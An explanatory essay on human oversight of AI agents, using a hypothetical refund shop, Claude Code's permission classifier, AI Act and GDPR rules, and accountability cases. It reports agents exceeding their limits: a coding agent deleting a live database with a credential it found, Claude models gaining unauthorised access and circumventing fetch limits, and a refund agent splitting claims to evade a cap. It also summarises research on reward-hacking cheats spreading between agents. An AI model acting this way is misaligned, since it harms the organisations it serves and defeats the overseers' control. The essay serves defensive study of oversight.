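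Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022–23. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

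In medicine, Liu and colleagues found that clinicians and AI rarely achieved the full benefit of combining their strengths. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians using a language model did not always outperform the model alone.

Dividing the work may help more than having a person check all of it. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the experiments also differed in other ways. The shop could let the system calculate refunds while employees judge whether a vase in a photograph broke in transit or in use.

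These averages are evidence against the belief that adding a person can only improve a decision. They don't settle whether to require approval for dangerous actions, because they usually measure overall accuracy or quality. A reviewer who wrongly rejects ten good refunds and stops one ruinous payment lowers the accuracy rate but may save the shop a great deal of money.

### When the approval step justifies a bad system

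Green argues that weak human oversight can do harm, because it makes people comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject. Of the 41 policies Green reviews, some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some emphasise human discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy the first kind by having someone approve the machine's decisions without checking them. The other two kinds require more, but Green finds that people who are free to overrule an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases. In several US jurisdictions, for example, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention.

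In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, partly because they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so one that can't change any is useless. Green argues that if the court doubted the score's accuracy, it should have dealt with those doubts directly.

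Oversight can also shift blame onto the person nearest the mistake. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Because the chief and the suppliers chose to use the system, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

Green also cites a counterexample, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Even a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors prevents some harm if the organisation would have run the system anyway. Green's objection applies when the organisation allows something riskier because a person approves it. Suppose the shop would cap automatic refunds at £50, but lets the agent propose £400 refunds because an employee approves them. If it handles 1,000 of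 these a month and 1% are wrong, reviewers who catch 13.6% of the errors would still let through nearly £3,500 in bad payments each month.

Green would still allow human review, but would require government agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm in important decisions. Before relying on its reviewers, a private organisation could apply the first requirement by measuring how many errors they catch.

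Checking a random sample in depth would help provide that evidence. Employees who spend 20 seconds on each of 10,000 refunds a month take about 56 hours. In the same time, they could examine 333 refunds for ten minutes each. If 1% of refunds are wrong, quick reviews with a catch rate of 13.6% would stop about 14 of the 100 errors. The in-depth checks would find only about three, after the shop had paid the refunds. But those three may reveal a fault that causes dozens of errors a month, and the sample gives the shop a rough estimate of its true error rate.

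The sample must be random, because people who choose what to check will tend to skip the errors that look right. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* summarises interviews with 17 developers, who described oversight in practice as spot-checking and rules of thumb. For small refunds, sampling is probably the better use of those 56 hours, since the shop can absorb an occasional loss. A large payment that nobody can recover needs to be checked beforehand, by a reviewer with enough time and information to refuse it.

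## How software holds an agent to its limits

A reviewer can stop a large payment only if the agent has to wait for approval. An instruction to wait may not be enough, so organisations also build limits into the software around the agent. Organisations usually need several kinds of limit, because each has gaps.

### Instructions and enforced limits

The shop could write "never refund more than £50" in its refund agent's instructions. The agent would probably comply most of the time, but it might misread the rule, lose track of it during a long task or follow a customer's message that contradicts it. If the payment service rejects any refund above £50, the limit holds even when the agent makes one of these mistakes.

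Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the Claude Code documentation, describes two ways to block an agent's actions. A user can type "don't push", meaning that the agent shouldn't send its changes to a shared code repository, and an automatic check will then block such commands. But the check finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so it can't enforce the instruction if Claude Code removes it when condensing a long conversation. For a guarantee, the documentation recommends a deny rule, which ordinary software applies to every tool call.

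An agent's instructions can also describe a limit that doesn't exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

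Instructions are still worth writing, because nobody can list every bad action in advance, and fixed rules can miss actions they were meant to catch. For example, Claude Code can require approval for any command that begins with "git push", but Anthropic warns that the rule doesn't match if an option comes between "git" and "push". The payment service's cap is harder to get around because it applies to the payment itself, however the agent words its request.

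### One tool call, layer by layer

Suppose a customer's message contains hidden instructions, and the refund agent responds by requesting a £400 refund to a new bank account.

The agent has to present a credential, a digital key that shows the payment service what the agent may do. Under the principle of least privilege, a credential should allow only what the task needs. The shop's agent needs to read orders, refund up to £50 to the original card and propose other payments. If its credential doesn't allow it to release a payment to a new account, the agent can only propose that payment, even if it follows the hidden instructions. The agent should also have its own credential, so that staff can revoke it without locking out a colleague.

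The agent might find someone else's credential, so it should work in an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine that holds only the files for the task and can connect only to the order records and the payment service. There it can't read the finance manager's saved passwords or open the bank's website. Isolation limits what an action can affect without anyone having to judge the action. Anthropic points out that the drawback is maintenance, because someone has to configure every new capability.

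Fixed rules then sort the request by its form. A deny rule blocks it, an allow rule lets it through, and an ask rule sends it to a person. The shop has already sorted its agent's actions by risk, so it can deny the deletion of order records and require approval for payments to new accounts. These rules are fast and predictable, but they don't check whether a permitted action makes sense. They would allow a £45 refund even if the customer's photograph showed the wrong vase.

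An automated check, usually a second model, examines the calls that need some judgement. It might flag the £400 payment because nobody at the shop asked for money to go to this account. The employee who must approve the payment should see that objection too.

A log records each call the agent makes, the credential it used, the rule or person that allowed the call, and the result. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and someone has to search it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three serious incidents. It didn't find a fourth, from January 2026, until August, because the first search had missed some transcripts. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and the search found nothing else as serious.

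Finally, staff need a way to stop the agent and undo what it has done. They should be able to revoke its credential at the payment service, because a stop button in the agent's own software may fail along with that software. They also have to cancel payments already in the queue. If the shop holds every payment to a new account for a day, an employee who spots the fraud the next morning can still cancel the £400 payment.

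### How Claude Code checks an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, ordinary software first applies the user's and the organisation's rules. It then lets through most actions that only read files, and most edits inside the project folder, which developers can review and reverse. Nearly everything else goes to a classifier, which decides whether to block the action. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

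The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes the results of tool calls, so hostile text on a web page can't influence the classifier directly. As a result, the classifier lacks some useful facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job number or invented it.

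Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, and the second takes a slower look at only the actions the first flagged. In an early test on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also cleared some real overreach, which raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague request as consent.

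Anthropic designed the classifier to never approve sending code or secrets to outside systems. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The classifier also blocks many other actions by default, including mass deletion of cloud storage, releases to live systems and changes to access permissions. The user can clear most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the repository's history, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

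When a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

Letting the agent continue after a block prevents a mistaken block from ruining a long task, but it also allows further attempts. Outside testers attacked the check, and after Anthropic strengthened it, it still missed about 7% of their artificial attacks, which were more malicious than ordinary work. If an agent made three different attempts, each with a 7% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 20% of the time.

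Auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session and asks the user to decide on the next action. A user who sees a prompt after three blocks has more reason to read it than one who has been approving actions all afternoon, though people refused far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did in Anthropic's test (13.6% against 89%). In an unattended session, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent continues with other work. The software also blocks an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

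An organisation's administrators can apply some of these limits to everyone. They can turn off auto mode or, as Anthropic explains, the bypass mode that skips approval prompts. They can also set deny rules that apply before the classifier checks an action and that no developer can override. Their instructions to the classifier can be weaker than deny rules, because a developer's exceptions can override the organisation's ordinary blocks. An administrator who never wants agents to change payroll records should therefore set a deny rule and preferably withhold the credential too.

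*Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's first announcement of the feature, recommended running it in an isolated environment. This is sensible wherever a check relies on a model's judgement.

### Limits in the service the agent uses

Claude Code applies its limits before a request leaves the developer's computer. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes limits that Railway, a company that hosts databases and other software, applies in its own systems. A customer can issue a credential for a whole account, one workspace or a single project. Changes made through Railway's dashboard wait in a list until someone reviews them, and administrators can hide the settings of sensitive environments from other staff. Railway also holds deletions for 48 hours, during which the customer can reverse them.

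Railway's delay and Claude Code's check complement each other. Railway has no access to the user's instructions to the agent, so it can't judge whether a deletion makes sense, but its delay works whichever agent sent the request and whatever the reason. Claude Code's check can stop a deletion that the user never wanted, but it doesn't help once a deletion has got through.

Railway's dedicated connection for agents offers a fixed set of tools, but an agent could still misuse one of them, or find another credential and bypass the connection. Abdelwahab therefore goes too far in claiming that an agent using the connection can't go rogue.

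### Two incidents and their missing layers

A coding agent got round Railway's protections in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the incident to 24 April. The agent was working on a task in a test environment when it found a Railway credential on the user's computer and used it to delete the live database. Crane, the company's founder, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the backups on Railway had gone too.

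Three layers were missing:

- **Least privilege:** the credential gave access to the whole account. Abdelwahab admits that a narrower one was available but that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious.
- **Isolation:** the agent could read a credential that its task didn't require.
- **Undo:** the 48-hour delay covered only deletions made through Railway's dashboard, and the direct connection that the agent used carried them out immediately.

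Any one of these would probably have saved the database or let the company restore it at once. Railway eventually recovered the data, as the founder confirmed in a message reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway now also delays deletions made through the direct connection.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described incidents on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a fee or access code, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. According to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, in most cases Claude couldn't finish the task as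 set and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It gave few details of each case, partly to protect the organisations involved, so outsiders can't tell which layer failed in each. But the tests evidently lacked isolation, since an agent's mistake could reach a real organisation. Anthropic has suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a check that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

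Anthropic thinks that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures, though it accepts that real tasks are often ambiguous. Cutting off internet access is a reliable remedy in tests, which can often use a copy of a website. An organisation whose agents have to work on other people's websites can't do this and has to rely more on credentials and checks.

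### Whether an AI check only moves the trust

An obvious objection to auto mode is that if an organisation can't trust one model to act, it has no better reason to trust a second model to judge the action. The usual reply is that the second model doesn't have to be perfect, provided that it makes different mistakes. The chance that both layers miss a dangerous action is:

```
P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)
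```

If two layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous actions get past both. That figure rises to 10%, no better than with one layer, if they always miss the same actions.

Claude Code's design should help prevent the agent and the classifier that checks its actions from making the same mistakes. Hidden instructions on a web page must first evade a scan of the page or work despite the warning it adds. The agent must then follow them, and the resulting action must pass the classifier, which isn't given the page's content. But Anthropic makes both the agent and the classifier, so similar training could give them similar blind spots.

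Outside evidence on how much protection the second model adds is limited. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test how well agents resist hidden instructions. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode, but on average only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test reveals little about the classifier's effect. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's own automatic reviewer switched on. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer, and Anthropic, a competitor, paid for the test, but the difference suggests that a second model can stop many attacks that would succeed against the first model alone.

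A human reviewer's mistakes may not be independent of a classifier's either. In Anthropic's test with dangerous commands, people and the classifier let through the same 110 commands, about ten more than expected if their mistakes had been unrelated.

Somebody still has to trust the check's supplier and the people who write its rules. An organisation can limit how much depends on that trust by adding controls that require no judgement. If the payment service caps automatic refunds at £2,000 a day, the shop can't lose more than that in a day through those refunds, even if the agent and the classifier are wrong about every claim.

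### When one agent's cheating spreads

Layers can also stop being independent because agents influence one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. The tests for each solution included an incorrect one, which correct code always failed. The agents' instructions were not to write code to fit the test and to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified.

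Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. If four agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, all four would cheat about once in 40,000 attempts. If each had a 94% chance, all four would cheat 78% of the time. Agreement among four such agents is therefore much weaker evidence than four independent checks.

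The automatic "accepted" label explains part of the effect. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut the share of agents who copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. A warning from an honest teammate in the team chat also worked much better before acceptance than after it. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, and 82% did when it was labelled "accepted" in the record.

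In another experiment, Vaid replaced the automatic label with the verdict of an AI reviewer. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so using one model for both jobs doesn't always produce the same mistakes. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 workers who saw them went on to cheat. Some of those 59 may not have copied what they saw, because 44% of agents in a different experiment cheated after reading only how acceptance worked. Even so, rejecting nearly every cheat is not enough to stop other agents from cheating.

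Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than its OpenAI counterpart. The percentages may not apply to other work, because all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

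Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, but nobody has tested this.

Suppose the shop runs several refund agents that share a file of notes, and one records that it got round the £50 limit by splitting a large claim into smaller refunds, all of which were accepted. The other agents may start doing the same, and a classifier that checks each refund separately might not flag any of them. A limit on the total refunded per order, enforced by the payment service, would still hold however many agents had read the note.

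## Who oversees the system, and who answers for it

Someone has to set a limit on refunds per order before the payment service can enforce it. Someone else should check that the limit makes sense, and when a refund goes wrong, a customer or a court will want to know who is responsible. If the shop doesn't assign these jobs in advance, the blame is likely to fall on whoever was most directly involved in the mistake.

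### Six roles

The shop could divide the work like this:

| Role | Who it might be | What this person may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of customer service | Whether to use the system, on which claims and up to what amount |
| Validator | A data scientist in another department | Whether the evidence supports those limits; can block a launch or a higher limit |
| Reviewer | A refund employee | Whether a payment that needs approval goes out |
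| Escalation contact | A senior refund employee | Cases that the agent or a reviewer passes on, including exceptions to the refund policy |
| Person who can stop the system | The manager on duty | When to halt automatic payments, without asking anyone first |
| Auditor | Someone who reports to the board | What to examine and report, but not individual claims or limits |

The owner answers for how the shop uses the system, including the choice of supplier and the number of reviewers. The duty manager can stop payments without anyone else's approval, but should need the owner and the validator to agree before restarting them. Agents also work at night, so somebody on every shift needs the power to stop payments.

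A small organisation can't spare six people for oversight, but one employee could safely review claims, take escalations and stop the system. Letting the owner validate the system is riskier, since the owner usually wants it to launch, and so is letting auditors assess their own validation work. US bank regulators made similar distinctions in their 2011 guidance on banks' statistical models. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, one regulator's copy of that text, separates ownership, control and compliance. It gives control staff the authority to restrict a model's use, and bars internal auditors who helped with validation from assessing the overall arrangements.

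### What each role needs, and how targets undermine it

People in every role need competence, information, time and the power to refuse, and the effect of lacking one depends on the role. An escalation contact who can't make exceptions can only repeat the original refusal. A validator who never sees the training data has to rely on the supplier's description of it, and a duty manager who gets the alert the next morning can't use the stop button in time.

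Under the 2011 bank guidance, the validator's work is "effective challenge", which depends on incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are easy to overlook because they don't appear on an organisation chart.

Suppose the head of customer service has promised the board faster refunds and gives reviewers a target of 120 claims in an eight-hour shift. That allows four minutes per claim, half the time needed to properly review a payment to a new bank account. A reviewer who spends 24 minutes establishing that one claim is fraudulent has used up the time for six. If the shop also counts complaints against reviewers, a refusal hurts them on both measures. Approving the fraud does them no harm, because the loss appears months later in somebody else's accounts. The targets therefore make it sensible for reviewers to approve everything, although nobody has told them to.

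The owner may also fail to notice errors that help the department. According to the FDIC text, people who use a model are less likely to challenge results that give them an advantage. If the agent wrongly pays £30 on claims worth £40, the refund bill falls and only the customers have a reason to look into it.

One remedy is for the validator to set a minimum review time and judge reviewers by how many planted errors they catch. At eight minutes per claim, the shop would need twice as many reviewers as at four. The owner may decide that this costs too much, but the shop then has a record that the owner chose weaker review, so nobody can later blame it on careless reviewers.

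### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which supplies a high-risk system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
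- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

These abilities have to be "appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances, which is open to interpretation. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the check as disproportionate.

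The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to find overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention time, although "support" might cover it. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. All these duties fall on organisations, and neither article makes the individual overseer liable for missing an error.

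An organisation could comply with much of this on paper without effective oversight. A provider can explain automation bias in a manual, and an overseer who has read it may still approve a bad decision. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have attended a course. Professional testers in Anthropic's study refused few dangerous commands, so only an experiment would show whether the overseers catch errors.

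Neither article applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two dates for the high-risk rules:

- **2 December 2027:** stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The original date was 2 August 2026.
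- **2 August 2028:** systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery.

The law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendment also clarified a grace period for systems already on the market. Some older systems may therefore remain exempt from the rules for longer.

The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, because the list doesn't include refunds. But if the shop used the same records to rank its employees, it would be running an employment system, and the duties would apply from December 2027.

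### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. When the exception rests on a contract or consent, the organisation must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

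The EU's data protection authorities say in their guidance on Article 22 that an organisation cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having an employee sign each one. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. This excludes the employee who confirms refunds in eight seconds and needs a manager's permission to refuse one.

The Court of Justice of the European Union went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. The court held that, even though a lender decides on the loan, calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to agree, carry out or end a contract (wording as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons).

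The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted, SCHUFA could call its score mere preparation, and Article 22 would not cover the calculation that decided the outcome. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the credit agency, not just the lender, must now comply. The judges sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exemption.

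The ruling applies according to how the lender uses the score, regardless of who signs the decision letter. It sets no percentage, so lenders have to judge whether they rely on the score too heavily to fall outside it. If 1,000 applicants fall below a cut-off and a lender refuses 985 of them, the score probably determined those refusals. If the lender considers other facts and refuses 600, the score is more plausibly one consideration among several. A high refusal rate isn't conclusive, since loan officers might have made the same decisions without the score. The lender could check by asking officers to decide a random sample of applications without seeing it.

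Lee and colleagues interviewed loan officers who have to explain refusals they can't change. In Europe, the ruling matters to staff in that position. A customer with a right to human intervention needs to reach someone who can change the decision. If the officer at the desk can't, the bank needs a working way to refer the customer to someone who can.

### Singapore's framework and the US bank guidance

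On 22 January 2026 in Davos, Singapore's government launched guidance written specifically for AI agents, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from its digital ministry, MDDI. Following the guidance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

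The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), recommends that the people who approve an agent's actions know the subject well enough to evaluate those actions and be trained in the ways agents commonly fail. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For high-risk actions, an organisation can require a written reason for approving or refusing. If the approver is unreachable, the software should deny the action.

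IMDA also recommends auditing the approvers by tracking how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. A very low override rate may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the agent is good. A reviewer who rejects 5% of refunds at random looks more alert than one who rejects almost none, but catches only one error in twenty. The shop would therefore learn more by planting errors and checking how many the reviewers catch, while using override rates and response times as an early warning that is easy to collect.

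The framework includes an example from PwC Singapore, where three agents draft sections of internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for the application and for ensuring that people oversee it. A technology risk team helps assess the risks and advises on controls. The firm's AI Factory, which builds and maintains the application, also monitors it, and the staff who use it must check and approve each draft. None of these roles includes the power to block a launch over the builders' objections, though PwC's wider rules may give someone that power. This arrangement is probably acceptable for first drafts of a report, but it wouldn't be for an agent that moves money.

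On 17 April 2026 the OCC, which regulates US national banks, replaced the 2011 bank guidance with a shorter text issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the FDIC (*Model Risk Management*, 2026). The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still calls for effective challenge by people with the expertise, independence and standing in the organisation to bring about changes. But it no longer says control staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. It also puts less weight on a bank's organisational structure, on the grounds that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review.

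The new guidance constrains banks much less. Banks that ignore it will face no supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI, leaving each bank to work out suitable controls for them. The regulators promised to ask for information on banks' use of AI, but had not yet done so in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

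Even where the guidance applies, it covers people who challenge a model as a whole, not people who review individual loans. A European bank that uses scores to decide on loans will have to provide for both kinds of overseer. A US bank that uses an agent for the same work has no specific federal model-risk guidance on who should be able to challenge the agent.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the people who work with it can absorb the moral and legal blame, even though they had limited control over what it did. The term comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest operator.

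One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots then stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but years of automated flying had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude. Elish argues that public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and neglected automation's role in them.

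Case histories like this can show how blame moves towards the operator, but not how often it does. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated counterparts when both make mistakes* (Awad and colleagues, 2020) offers some experimental support. Participants judged invented crashes in cars where a person and a machine shared control. They mostly blamed whichever had made a mistake, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the person. The participants had nothing at stake, and a jury that hears weeks of evidence might reason differently.

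### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had repeatedly looked down during the trip and looked up only about a second before the impact.

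The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact but did not brake for another second, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking system so that it wouldn't interfere with the self-driving software.

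Some of the failures were in how Uber organised the work. The company had recently gone from two people in each car to one. It recorded drivers on camera, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers, and failure to deal with the complacency that automation causes.

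The criminal case was narrower. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez had working brakes and steering, and the police concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. She had much more control than a loan officer has over a refusal, so blaming her was fair but incomplete. Uber had given one person a monotonous watching task of the kind that people have been known to do badly since Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, then removed the second operator and the automatic braking that might have covered for a lapse. Herzberg might well have lived, even with Vasquez looking at her phone, if Uber had kept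 both and checked the recordings.

Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family and closed its test programme in Arizona, but only the driver faced criminal charges, not the people who had decided how to staff the car. A crime is harder to prove against a company, where many people contribute to a decision, than against a driver on video.

### The case for naming someone

Organisations should still hold individuals responsible. If nobody in particular answers for the refund system, each person can assume that someone else has checked it. In the flight-simulator experiments, accountability also reduced automation bias.

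Accountability doesn't always make people more careful. In their research review *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people think more carefully when they know beforehand that they will have to justify a decision to an audience whose view they don't know and which cares about how they reached it. People who learn afterwards that they must justify a decision tend to defend what they have already done. Finding someone to blame after an accident therefore can't make the original decision more careful. Employees who know that their boss wants fast approvals also know their audience's view, and will probably approve quickly to satisfy it.

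Since 2016, British regulators have required banks to name a senior manager responsible for each important area, and they can penalise a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. In a regulator's own evaluation in 2020, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the scheme had improved individual behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms have an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. But the scheme does name people who can hire staff, change limits and shut down operations.

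The main condition for fairly naming someone as responsible is that they could have changed the limits, added reviewers or switched the system off. The shop's head of customer service could have done so, and should therefore answer for the results. A reviewer could not, and should answer only for reviewing properly with the time and information available. By that standard, Vasquez would still answer for looking at her phone, but a named executive would also answer for sending her out alone.

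Reviewers who are accountable only for the process may take more care over their paperwork than over the claim they are reviewing. Testing them with planted errors is a partial safeguard.

### What workers can help to decide

The people who review claims often know first that a limit is wrong, but many organisations don't ask them. *Invisible Bystanders*, a report by the UTS Human Technology Institute, draws on discussions with Australian nurses, retail workers and public servants from February to April 2024. It reports that employers weren't consulting these workers about the development or use of AI. The workers weren't opposed to AI, and wanted help with paperwork. They knew little about AI at first, but after discussion they made useful points about its legal, ethical and practical problems. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't show how commonly employers fail to consult workers.

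Workers' control over a system depends heavily on whether their employer must inform them, consult them or get their consent. Article 26 of the AI Act requires an employer to inform the affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but not to consult them or get their consent. However, Article 2(11), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows national laws and collective agreements that are more favourable to workers.

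German law goes further for some systems. Works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The employer can't introduce such technology without the council's agreement, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The refund system would probably qualify if it logged how long each employee took to approve a claim. The works council would then be in a strong position to negotiate review times, or a ban on using the logs to rank staff.

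However, the right depends on monitoring, so it doesn't cover every use of AI. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they did with it. A system that only decided customers' claims and kept no data on staff might also fall outside the right, however much it changed their work.

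Spain's national agreement for the banking sector, published in March 2021, is an example of workers bargaining over automated decisions. It gives employees a right, with legal exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based only on automated variables. Employees who disagree with a decision made by an algorithm alone can ask for a person designated by the bank to intervene. Banks must also tell employee representatives when decisions about staff rest exclusively on digital models, and explain what data the models use, how they work and how the bank has evaluated the results.

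Under the agreement, a bank could argue that a decision wasn't based only on an algorithm because a manager had signed it. The SCHUFA ruling was meant to remove this weakness from the GDPR. A stronger clause would apply whenever the manager nearly always follows the system. The agreement also covers decisions about bank staff but gives them no say over the loan refusals they have to explain to customers.

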